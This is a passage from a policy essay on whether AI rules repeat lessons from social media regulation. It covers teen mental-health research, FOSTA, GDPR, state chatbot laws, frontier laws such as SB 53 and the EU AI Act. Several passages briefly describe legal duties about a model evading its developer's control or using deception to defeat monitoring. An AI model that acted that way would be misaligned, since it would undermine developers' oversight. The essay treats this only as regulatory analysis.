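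That was sensible advice, given what happened with broadband in Europe. The Framework also accepted that governments might need to protect privacy and prevent fraud. But it was a policy for online shops, and Facebook did not exist until 2004. Congress deserves more of the criticism, because it left the approach largely alone for the next twenty years while the industry changed completely.

### Four different regrets

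Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI in May 2023 by saying, "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media." *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media Reform* (Carlton and Neikrie, 2023) quotes him as adding that Congress must now act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". Most politicians of both parties would probably agree, but they have at least four different failures in mind.

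Lawmakers' most common regret is harm to children. In January 2024 Senator Lindsey Graham told Mark Zuckerberg and other chief executives that they had "blood on your hands". Some people who share this regret are thinking of sexual exploitation or posts about suicide. Others worry about feeds that are hard to stop watching, as the Center for AI Policy does in *Congress Should Not Repeat Social Media Mistakes in an AI World* (2024). The main proposal, the Kids Online Safety Act, would make platforms design their products to reduce harm to minors.

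A second regret is about false information. In 2021 Senator Amy Klobuchar proposed making platforms liable when their algorithms promoted health misinformation. A third is about privacy, which became a major issue in 2018, when the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Senator John Kennedy told Zuckerberg that April that he did not want to vote to regulate Facebook, but that he would. The last is about concentrated power. David Cicilline, who led a House investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, said in 2020 that the companies "have monopoly power" and that some needed to be broken up.

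In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media*, published on Schneier on Security, Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly made social media harmful, and that AI has all five. For example, a chatbot funded by advertising might recommend a toaster because the manufacturer paid, which the user would find harder to notice than an advert beside search results. An AI personal assistant that knows someone's habits would be hard to leave. They think the biggest mistake was leaving social media unregulated, and they recommend antitrust enforcement, rules that let people move their data between companies, limits on advertising, and AI models built by the government.

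Most of these remedies would do little to prevent harmful conversations between chatbots and teenagers. A small company with no advertising and no market power could still release a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Likewise, an age limit would leave a monopoly in place. Someone who says AI needs the rules social media should have had could therefore mean very different rules.

Some remedies also conflict. A platform has to check everyone's age to keep out children, usually by collecting identity documents or face scans from adults. If the law requires a parent's consent, the platform must also establish who the parent is. Someone who mainly regrets the loss of privacy might reasonably prefer no age limit.

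Lawmakers disagree about whether platforms remove too much content or too little. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* reports that in 2015, 74% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. After the 2016 election, their complaints diverged. Many in both parties want to narrow Section 230, Democrats so that platforms remove more content and Republicans so that they remove less. According to the R Street Institute, sponsors of one bill suggested that it would do both.

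### Would earlier rules have helped?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that usually opposes new technology rules, doubts that earlier regulation would have produced a better internet. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* points out that people disagree about what a better internet would be. Even when they agree on a goal, they get stuck on how to reach it, as Congress has for years over a national privacy law. The laws that pass can have unintended effects. ITIF also asks how lawmakers could have agreed on the right rules twenty years ago when they still can't today.

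The point about hindsight is valid mainly for detailed rules about known harms. Lawmakers could have required platforms to give independent researchers access to data without predicting whether the problem would be body image, election lies or something else. Waiting for evidence is a weak policy when the companies hold most of it. In 2019 Facebook's researchers reported that Instagram made body image worse for about a third of the teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies. The public found out in 2021, because an employee leaked the documents.

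At least one legislator saw a problem at the time. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. Edward Markey, one of its sponsors, had wanted a higher age and later told the *Wall Street Journal*, "It was too young and I knew it was too young then." A limit of 16 might not have helped, though. The law covered data collection, not what children saw. It also exempted general-audience websites from most of its duties unless they actually knew that a user was a child, and many children lied about their age.

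Europe's experience is some evidence that moderately stricter American laws would not have changed much. The EU had a general data protection law from 1995, and under the electronic commerce rules it adopted in 2000, a host lost its protection from liability if it knew about illegal material and did not act. Europeans still ended up with the same platforms and many of the same complaints, and the EU adopted much stricter rules for platforms in 2022. This evidence isn't conclusive, because European regulators enforced the early privacy law weakly and the largest platforms were designed for the American market.

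ITIF is probably right that Congress could not have written a good social media code in 2004. But Congress could have imposed a duty to disclose and set a deadline for reviewing Section 230, neither of which needed much foresight.

### How much does social media harm young people?

Of lawmakers' regrets, the one about children has the most research behind it. Some of the best evidence comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to one American college after another. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students at colleges that got it earlier and later. They found that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the estimated effect of losing a job.

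An effect of this size is small for the average student but can matter for a population. Suppose that mental health follows a bell curve, that 10% of students need treatment, and that everyone's mental health worsens by 0.085 standard deviations. The share who need treatment rises to about 11.6%, which is 16,000 more students in every million. But these were college students using a website that had no video and, for most of the period, no news feed. The effect on a 13-year-old using TikTok could be larger or smaller.

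Before the 2020 US election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid about 35,000 adult users to leave Facebook or Instagram, most for one week and the rest for six. The longer break improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25. But someone who leaves while their friends stay may miss out socially, so the experiment could understate the benefit of everyone leaving together. The college study did not have this problem because Facebook reached whole campuses at once.

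Sceptics rely more on surveys. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and others objected that the analysis lumped television and other screens together with social media, and boys together with girls. They found a considerably stronger link for girls who used social media heavily. Unhappy teenagers may go online more, so we can't tell from a correlation which came first.

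Researchers also disagree about what the experiments show as a group. Christopher Ferguson combined 27 of them and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that some of the experiments tested breaks of a day or less, when people may miss their phones, and that breaks of a week or more tended to help. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that existing research did not show that social media changed adolescents' health across the whole population.

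Social media probably does a small amount of harm on average and more to some groups, particularly girls and young women. That is a much weaker claim than that it caused most of the recent rise in teenage depression. These averages are also a poor measure of rare and terrible harms such as sexual extortion. Blackmail of one child in ten thousand wouldn't noticeably change the results of a national survey, but lawmakers have good reason to act on it anyway, and a rule against that crime would look very different from a limit on screen time.

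### What the corrective laws did

Congress has made only one substantial cut to Section 230. In 2018, a law known as FOSTA removed the protection for certain claims about sex trafficking and made it a crime to run a website with intent to promote prostitution. Much of the pressure for it came from anger at Backpage, a website full of advertisements for sex, some of which involved trafficked children. But the FBI seized Backpage five days before the president signed FOSTA. Prosecutors did not need the new law to act against the site, because Section 230 had never blocked federal prosecutions.

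In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that prosecutors had used the new criminal charge in only one case and had succeeded with older ones such as money laundering. The office also found that the market had scattered and partly moved to websites abroad, which made it harder for police to find victims and gather evidence. The law has still been of some use, because courts have since let some victims' lawsuits go ahead.

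FOSTA also affected people it was not meant to target. In a survey of 98 sex workers by the advocacy group Hacking//Hustling, 72% said their income had become less stable after the law, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents were not a random sample, and some of these effects came from the loss of Backpage. Nobody has a reliable count of trafficking victims to test whether the law achieved its main aim. Still, Congress could have passed a narrower law that let trafficking victims sue without creating a broad new crime related to prostitution. On the evidence so far, FOSTA largely missed its target.

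The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, had a clearer effect on its target. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites' use of outside technology companies, many of which track visitors, fell by 15% soon after the GDPR took effect. But websites mostly dropped the smaller companies, so the market became about 17% more concentrated, which benefited Google. By the end of 2018, total use of these companies had returned to its earlier level.

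The effect on apps was larger. Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that left had few users, and some presumably left because they had been misusing data, which the law was meant to stop. The missing new apps are a more serious loss, because developers can't predict which of their apps will become popular. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente found that profits fell by about 8% at companies exposed to the law. Small technology firms did worst, and the largest were hardly affected.

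The GDPR did address privacy, so it was not misdirected. But it also weakened competition, which is a poor result for anyone who mainly regrets the power of Google and Facebook. Regret over social media also only partly explains the GDPR. The European Commission proposed it in 2012, six years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, to replace the 1995 law.

Age checks have been easy to evade. When American states began requiring pornographic websites to verify ages, David Lang, Zeve Sanderson and colleagues compared internet searches in those states with searches elsewhere in the country. Searches for the largest website that complied fell by 51%, but searches for a large one that didn't rose by 48%, and searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%. Search data can't separate children from adults, but if many children also switched, the laws sent them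 to websites less willing to follow any rules.

Australia's government had similar doubts in 2023, when it declined to require age checks for pornography because every available method had problems with privacy, security or accuracy. A year later, Parliament passed a much broader law for social media. Since 10 December 2025, the major platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. Platforms that fail to do so face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

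By mid-January 2026, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, which means many of these accounts must have been duplicates or out of use. The figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, because some will have opened new accounts with a false age and others can still watch videos without logging in.

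An improvement in mental health will be harder to detect. If the true effect of social media is 0.085 standard deviations and half of young users leave, the average would improve by only about 0.04 standard deviations. A survey would need roughly 10,000 young people before the change and another 10,000 after it to detect this reliably, and even then something else might have changed in the meantime. So researchers will have to compare Australia with similar countries that had no age limit, which will get harder as more countries adopt one.

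## Which risks do today's AI rules address?

People who think AI rules repeat the worries of the social media era usually point to chatbot bills. Washington, the American states and Brussels differ considerably in how much of their AI regulation such bills make up and in what the rest covers.

### What federal documents mention

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 US federal documents about AI from an archive kept by a research centre at Georgetown University. The documents date from January 2020 to 20 January 2026 and include executive orders, agency guidance and enacted laws, but also bills that never passed. The results therefore show what officials have paid attention to, which can differ a lot from what companies have to do.

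A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored every document on 24 risks. A document got 1 if it didn't mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it set out measures with clear procedures, which usually took at least a paragraph. The table gives some of Hung and colleagues' results.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
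|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Races between developers or states | 251 | 36.7% | 41 |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 19.0% | 50 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 13.3% | 25 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12.0% | 24 |
| Toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
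| Concentrated power | 21 | 3.1% | 1 |
| Several AI systems interacting | 9 | 1.3% | 1 |

Toxic content means harmful or inappropriate material, such as hate speech, pornography or dangerous advice. It is the closest match to the content harm that most chatbot bills address, while AI pursuing its own goals is the closest match to agentic misalignment. Both risks appear in the same number of documents. Toxic content gets detailed measures more often, but that gap would disappear if the language model had misjudged three or four documents in each group.

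Both categories are narrow, but wider ones give much the same result. Harmful content also includes false claims, and adding the documents on false information (91) and on the loss of a shared sense of reality (41) to those on toxic content gives 170 mentions. Adding dangerous capabilities (123) and interacting AI systems (9) to AI pursuing its own goals also gives 170. Both totals count some documents more than once, and many of the documents on dangerous capabilities are probably about people misusing AI, for instance to design a weapon. Still, there is no sign in these figures that federal officials concentrated on harmful content and neglected AI systems that act on their own. They paid little attention to either and were most interested in weaknesses that attackers could exploit, followed by poor oversight (267 documents) and systems that don't work reliably (261).

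### How far to trust the scores

The counts for rare risks are the least reliable. Suppose the model wrongly detects a risk in 2% of the documents that don't mention it. For security flaws, this adds about 7 false mentions to a total of 332, which hardly matters. For AI pursuing its own goals, it adds about 13, a third of the total.

The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score the documents after comparing several models with human experts on only six of them. If those six were typical of the 684, there is about a 70% chance that none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, so the comparison may not have tested how well the model detects that risk. An appendix also swaps the definitions of fraud and cyberattacks. If the model was given the same text, the counts for those two risks, 160 and 112, may also be swapped.

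A document had to discuss a risk to score above 1. A bill that required outside tests before every release could considerably reduce the danger from misaligned agents, but it would get no credit for this if it never mentioned such agents. Every document counts equally, so a section on hydrology fellowships in a flood-monitoring law has the same weight as a major executive order.

The archive mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, which matters a great deal for some industries. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 20% of the federal documents on fraud and scams mention finance. Hung and colleagues point out that finance is already heavily regulated, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

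Grouping bills with laws also hides a difference in the risks they address. Congress has not passed a frontier law, meaning one that places safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models. But in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. So one of the clearest federal duties prompted by AI concerns content, even though the larger collection of documents shows no such emphasis.

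### Do experts worry about the same risks?

A Delphi study asks experts for anonymous estimates over several rounds and shows them the group's answers and reasons between rounds so they can change their minds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 272 experts between September and November 2025, using the same 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might do within five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable such as a global collapse of democracy.

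The experts first assumed that governments and companies would take no new precautions. On average, they expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities (a 21.5% chance of catastrophe), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), concentrated power (18.0%), races between developers or states (16.6%) and false information (12.8%). The average severity of these five ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their order by severity means very little. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals at about 17%, but at 9% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

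Of the top five risks, concentrated power gets by far the least attention in federal AI documents. Only 21 mention it, and one addresses it in detail. Concentrated power is also one of lawmakers' regrets about social media, so few of these documents reflect that regret.

Emotional dependence on AI, including companion chatbots, falls under overreliance and unsafe use, a category that ranked 20th of the 24 risks for severity. But when Saeri and colleagues asked every expert to choose the three risks that concerned them most, the category ranked 8th. The severity scale partly explains the difference. An event that kills up to 99 people reaches only the third of its five levels, so a risk that leads to the deaths of a few teenagers every year will look minor.

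The scale also sets a lower bar for financial losses than for deaths. A risk can count as catastrophic if it causes $100 billion in losses or a million deaths, but US agencies often value preventing one death at around $10 million, which would make $100 billion equivalent to 10,000 deaths. This probably raises the figures for risks such as cyberattacks, which are more likely to cost a great deal of money than to kill a million people.

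The estimates may also be too high overall. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. These problems affect the absolute figures more than the comparisons between risks, unless people who study misalignment are more pessimistic than other specialists.

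More importantly, nobody asked the experts which precautions would work. Officials might reasonably write more rules about a moderate risk they know how to reduce than about a severe one they don't. So a mismatch between documents and expert opinion is a reason to look more closely at a rule, but it can't show that the rule is miscalibrated.

### Chatbots lead in the states

State legislatures have been much more active than Congress and have different priorities. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counted 109 state AI laws enacted by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. Legislators were most active on companion chatbots, introducing over 100 bills and enacting 14, six in Democratic-controlled states and eight in Republican-controlled states.

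The numbers have grown since. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. California enacted another chatbot law in September and New York did so in October, bringing the year's total to at least 16 by Babwah Brennen's count. A review published on 1 September used a narrower definition and found companion chatbot laws in only 12 states, including California and New York, which had both passed their first ones in 2025.

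Frontier laws are much rarer. California and New York enacted them in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Connecticut adopted only one part of these laws, which protects frontier developers' employees who report dangers. States have passed about sixteen chatbot laws in 2026 but only one full frontier law.

The imbalance is recent. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) sorted 210 bills from 42 states that could affect private companies. Chatbots accounted for 3.8% of them and frontier or foundation models for 2.9%, a difference of two or three bills. The larger categories were government use of AI (14.6%), automated decisions with serious consequences for people (11.7%), generative AI (10.9%), employment (9.6%) and health (8.8%). Only about 9% of the bills had become law by October 2025.

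The number of chatbot bills therefore seems to have increased more than tenfold in a year. Some of the increase is due to different counting methods, since Gluck and colleagues gave each bill one main category and discussed some chatbot laws under health. But the increase would still be large under any plausible recount.

While chatbot bills multiplied, states retreated from another kind of AI law. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad act against algorithmic discrimination, which happens when an automated system treats people unfairly because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. The act would have required companies to assess and manage this risk in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Industry groups and free-market advocates said such laws would hold back innovation. No similar bill became law in 2025, and Virginia's governor vetoed one. In 2026 Colorado's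 legislators cut back their act substantially, and Babwah Brennen describes the year as a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

This change is easy to overlook in a debate about whether lawmakers should worry more about harmful conversations or disobedient agents. A system that rejects a qualified applicant shows no one harmful content and may be doing exactly what its user asked. More modest consumer laws have survived, including at least six new state laws this year that restrict how health insurers use AI and others that limit its use in setting prices.

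### What chatbot laws require

In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared the laws in that narrower group of 12 states. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the rest take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system. They also require a procedure for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and referring that person to a crisis service.

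Ten of the 12 add protections for minors. Companies usually have to take reasonable measures to block sexual material, avoid rewards designed to keep children talking, and prevent emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from seeking an adult's help. They also generally have to give parents some control over privacy settings and screen time. Several states also forbid companies to let a chatbot present itself as a licensed therapist, and Colorado extends the ban to other professions, including lawyers and dietitians.

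Despite their similarities, the laws differ in important details. Most protections for minors apply only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a child. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate users' ages, although Georgia limits this duty according to the risk that a child will access features that can produce sexual material.

Connecticut instead forbids a company to offer a companion chatbot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A general-purpose language model is capable of almost any conversation, so some companies may decide that excluding minors is the only safe course. Under a duty to take reasonable measures, by contrast, a company that has tested its chatbot and added good filters can defend itself even if something goes wrong.

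New York's original law had no special protections for children, and its new one adds many. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that the law bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, including pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and holding lewd conversations. Companies must offer several ways to check a user's age, including at least one that does not require government ID, and must delete the age data afterwards. These requirements partly answer the objection that age checks threaten privacy. According to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, the penalties can include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

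Levy also describes California's September law, under which developers must work out how their chatbots could harm children, explain what they did to prevent it, and have an outside auditor check them. This is closer to how regulators treat medicines or aircraft than to a list of banned phrases, because companies must look for dangers the legislature may not have thought of.

Nearly all of this concerns what a chatbot says and to whom. The laws that Tobey and colleagues reviewed, except Hawaii's, exempt chatbots with business purposes or other narrow functions. These exemptions make sense for a law about companionship, since a teenager is unlikely to become attached to an airline's booking assistant. But they also exclude many of the systems that can act on their own.

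### What frontier laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify and address catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased models from theft. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

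The text, available as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk in two steps. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
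- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The law therefore explicitly covers loss of control. The second item also concerns AI systems acting largely on their own, so two of the three items are relevant to agents if the possible damage is large enough.

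SB 53 also applies to models that the public can't use. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This includes the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. Lawmakers writing chatbot rules have little reason to cover internal use, because teenagers aren't using a company's unreleased models.

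Developers have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception also counts if a model uses it to defeat its developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased. Developers have to report such deception even if no one has been hurt, so this is one of the few parts of the law that could produce a warning before a disaster.

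New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. Legislators amended it before it took effect, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that it now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's bill text includes the same clause about "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, and that New York is creating an office within its financial regulator to enforce the law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

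Illinois's SB 315 follows the same general model and also starts in 2027. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audit addresses the other two laws' reliance on self-assessment. A company can write, apply and assess its own framework in good faith and the framework can still be inadequate, and outsiders may not find out until something fails.

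### Europe started from product safety

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, resembles Europe's laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. It sorts AI systems by the risk of their intended use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens' social behaviour and manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm. Most of its detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in a regulated product and AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit, education and policing.

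The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The maker must also show that the system meets these requirements before putting it on the market. For less risky systems, the main duty is transparency. For example, a chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with AI.

This structure works best for products with a definite purpose. A regulator can check whether software for ranking job applicants is accurate and fair at that task. A general-purpose model can write poems, give medical advice and run a company's accounts, so its developer can't assess every use in advance. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

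Those duties have applied since August 2025. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exceptions for open models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Developers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

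The definition of systemic risk covers large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths and leaves more room for judgement than California's definition does. A more specific code of practice, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

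The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an EU amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for sensitive uses such as hiring will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and duties for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027.

The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to create fake nude images of real people. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The EU delayed its broad product rules by a year or more but brought in this narrow rule against content harm within about four months. This doesn't necessarily mean it considers fake images more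 important than unfair hiring, because a ban on one kind of app needs little preparation, whereas companies were still waiting for technical standards that would tell them how to comply with the high-risk rules.

### Why counting laws misleads

The state figures are more than ten times higher for chatbots than for frontier models, but they don't measure how much American lawmakers care about each, because one state's frontier law can have national reach. A frontier law applies to companies, and only a handful of American companies train models large enough to qualify. Several of the most important have their headquarters in California, and the others want customers there, so SB 53 alone can bind nearly every leading American developer. If ten more states copied it, the number of frontier laws would rise from three to thirteen, but the new laws would cover almost no additional companies.

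A chatbot law mainly protects people in the state that passes it. The 12 states that Tobey and colleagues examined have about 30% of the American population, so most children live somewhere without one. Advocates who want to protect all of them through state law have to win in state after state, and each win adds to the number of laws. The gap in protection between states is smaller in practice, since a company may find it simpler to change its chatbot everywhere than to maintain a separate version for a state like Nebraska. But it can also limit the changes to the states that require them, which is harder to do with changes to how it trains a model.

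Covering more companies does not make a law stronger. SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and precautions, whereas New York's new chatbot law forbids particular behaviour and lets the attorney general ask a court to shut the product down. Under SB 53, a developer with revenue of $400 million must report serious incidents but need not publish a framework. A foreign company that lets Americans download its models for free may be hard for any state to regulate.

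Counts of AI statutes also leave out government action that needs no new law. In October eight states sued OpenAI under their existing consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. Babwah Brennen notes that the Trump administration, which has opposed state frontier laws, has restricted or delayed the release of advanced models on national security grounds. Such a delay may affect a developer more than a law requiring it to publish a document.

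A large developer in California that offers both a companion chatbot and a frontier model must have an independent auditor check whether it complies with the chatbot law on children's safety. For catastrophic risk, including the risk that the model will evade the developer's control, the company need only describe its approach to using outside assessors and report how far they were involved.

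## Is the social media comparison the reason for that pattern?

American states have passed far more chatbot laws than frontier laws this year, and many of the politicians behind chatbot bills say that Congress failed on social media. Teenagers also died after long conversations with chatbots, their parents sued, and the president threatened to challenge other kinds of state AI law. Any of these might have produced similar laws even without regret over social media.

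### What would count as evidence?

Speeches are the easiest evidence to find, but also the weakest. When the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who helped write it, said, "We've learned a lesson we can't rely on social media to regulate itself" (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*). Suppose a senator acting out of regret has a 90% chance of mentioning social media, and a senator with other motives has a 60% chance, because the comparison is popular. Someone who initially thought the two motives equally likely should be only 60% sure, after hearing the speech, that the senator acted out of regret.

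A bill's text is better evidence. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) opens with five findings, none of which states that Congress should have regulated social media earlier. The first mentions social media only in stating that companies increasingly offer chatbots on social media platforms and in other apps that minors use. The other four concern sexual content, manipulation, grooming, addiction and self-harm.

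Some of the bill's wording comes from older internet laws. The bill defines a chatbot partly as an "interactive computer service", the term Congress used in Section 230. Companies would have to check ages with government identification or another "commercially reasonable method", and a 2023 Texas law on pornographic websites offers nearly the same two options. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that the bill imports the worst features of existing age-verification systems. However, the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025, four months before senators introduced the GUARD Act. Drafters who wanted an age check that could survive in court had a good reason to copy the Texas one, regardless of their views on social media.

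Other clauses would make little sense for social media. A chatbot would have to remind users every 30 minutes that it is not human, and it could not claim to be a licensed therapist, doctor or lawyer. So the drafters borrowed a method of checking ages but also thought about what chatbots do differently.

The most convincing evidence would be a rule against content harm from AI that lawmakers proposed before AI had caused any. The closest example is a bill from 2023. Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media* reported that in May of that year Blumenthal and Senator Cory Booker told colleagues that Congress had failed on social media. A month later, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley introduced the bill, which would have denied Section 230's protection to companies that make generative AI. They did so more than a year before the first American lawsuit over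 a teenager's death linked to a chatbot, and the lesson plainly came from social media. But the bill covered any harm that might lead to a lawsuit, and it never became law.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders. The case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, was settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. According to ABC 17 News, the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas.

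The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence in Raine v. OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the case with 12 others (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

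The timing of the legislation fits these cases much better than it fits regret over social media. For two years after Blumenthal's 2023 speech, there was no federal bill to keep minors away from companion chatbots. Then, in September 2025, Garcia and Raine's father testified at a Senate hearing that Hawley chaired. Within a month Hawley was circulating a draft of the GUARD Act (Axios, *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill*, 2025), and he introduced it on 28 October with bereaved parents present. At the committee vote, he spoke about Setzer's death (K-12 Dive). Senator Mark Warner has often said that Congress failed on social media, but the reason he gave for sponsoring this bill was that chatbots were contributing to self-harm (Senator Warner's office, *Warner Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025).

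The lawsuits grew partly out of the dispute over social media, though. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the families who settled with Character.AI, was already suing social media companies, and its lawyer Matthew Bergman also testified to the Senate against Section 230 (Tech Policy Press, *Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230*). Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* noted before the September hearing that several of the senators taking part had worked on children's online safety for years. The dispute over social media had therefore produced lawyers, legal arguments and senators who were ready when the first chatbot cases appeared, so counting the lawsuits purely as a rival explanation underestimates how much social media contributed.

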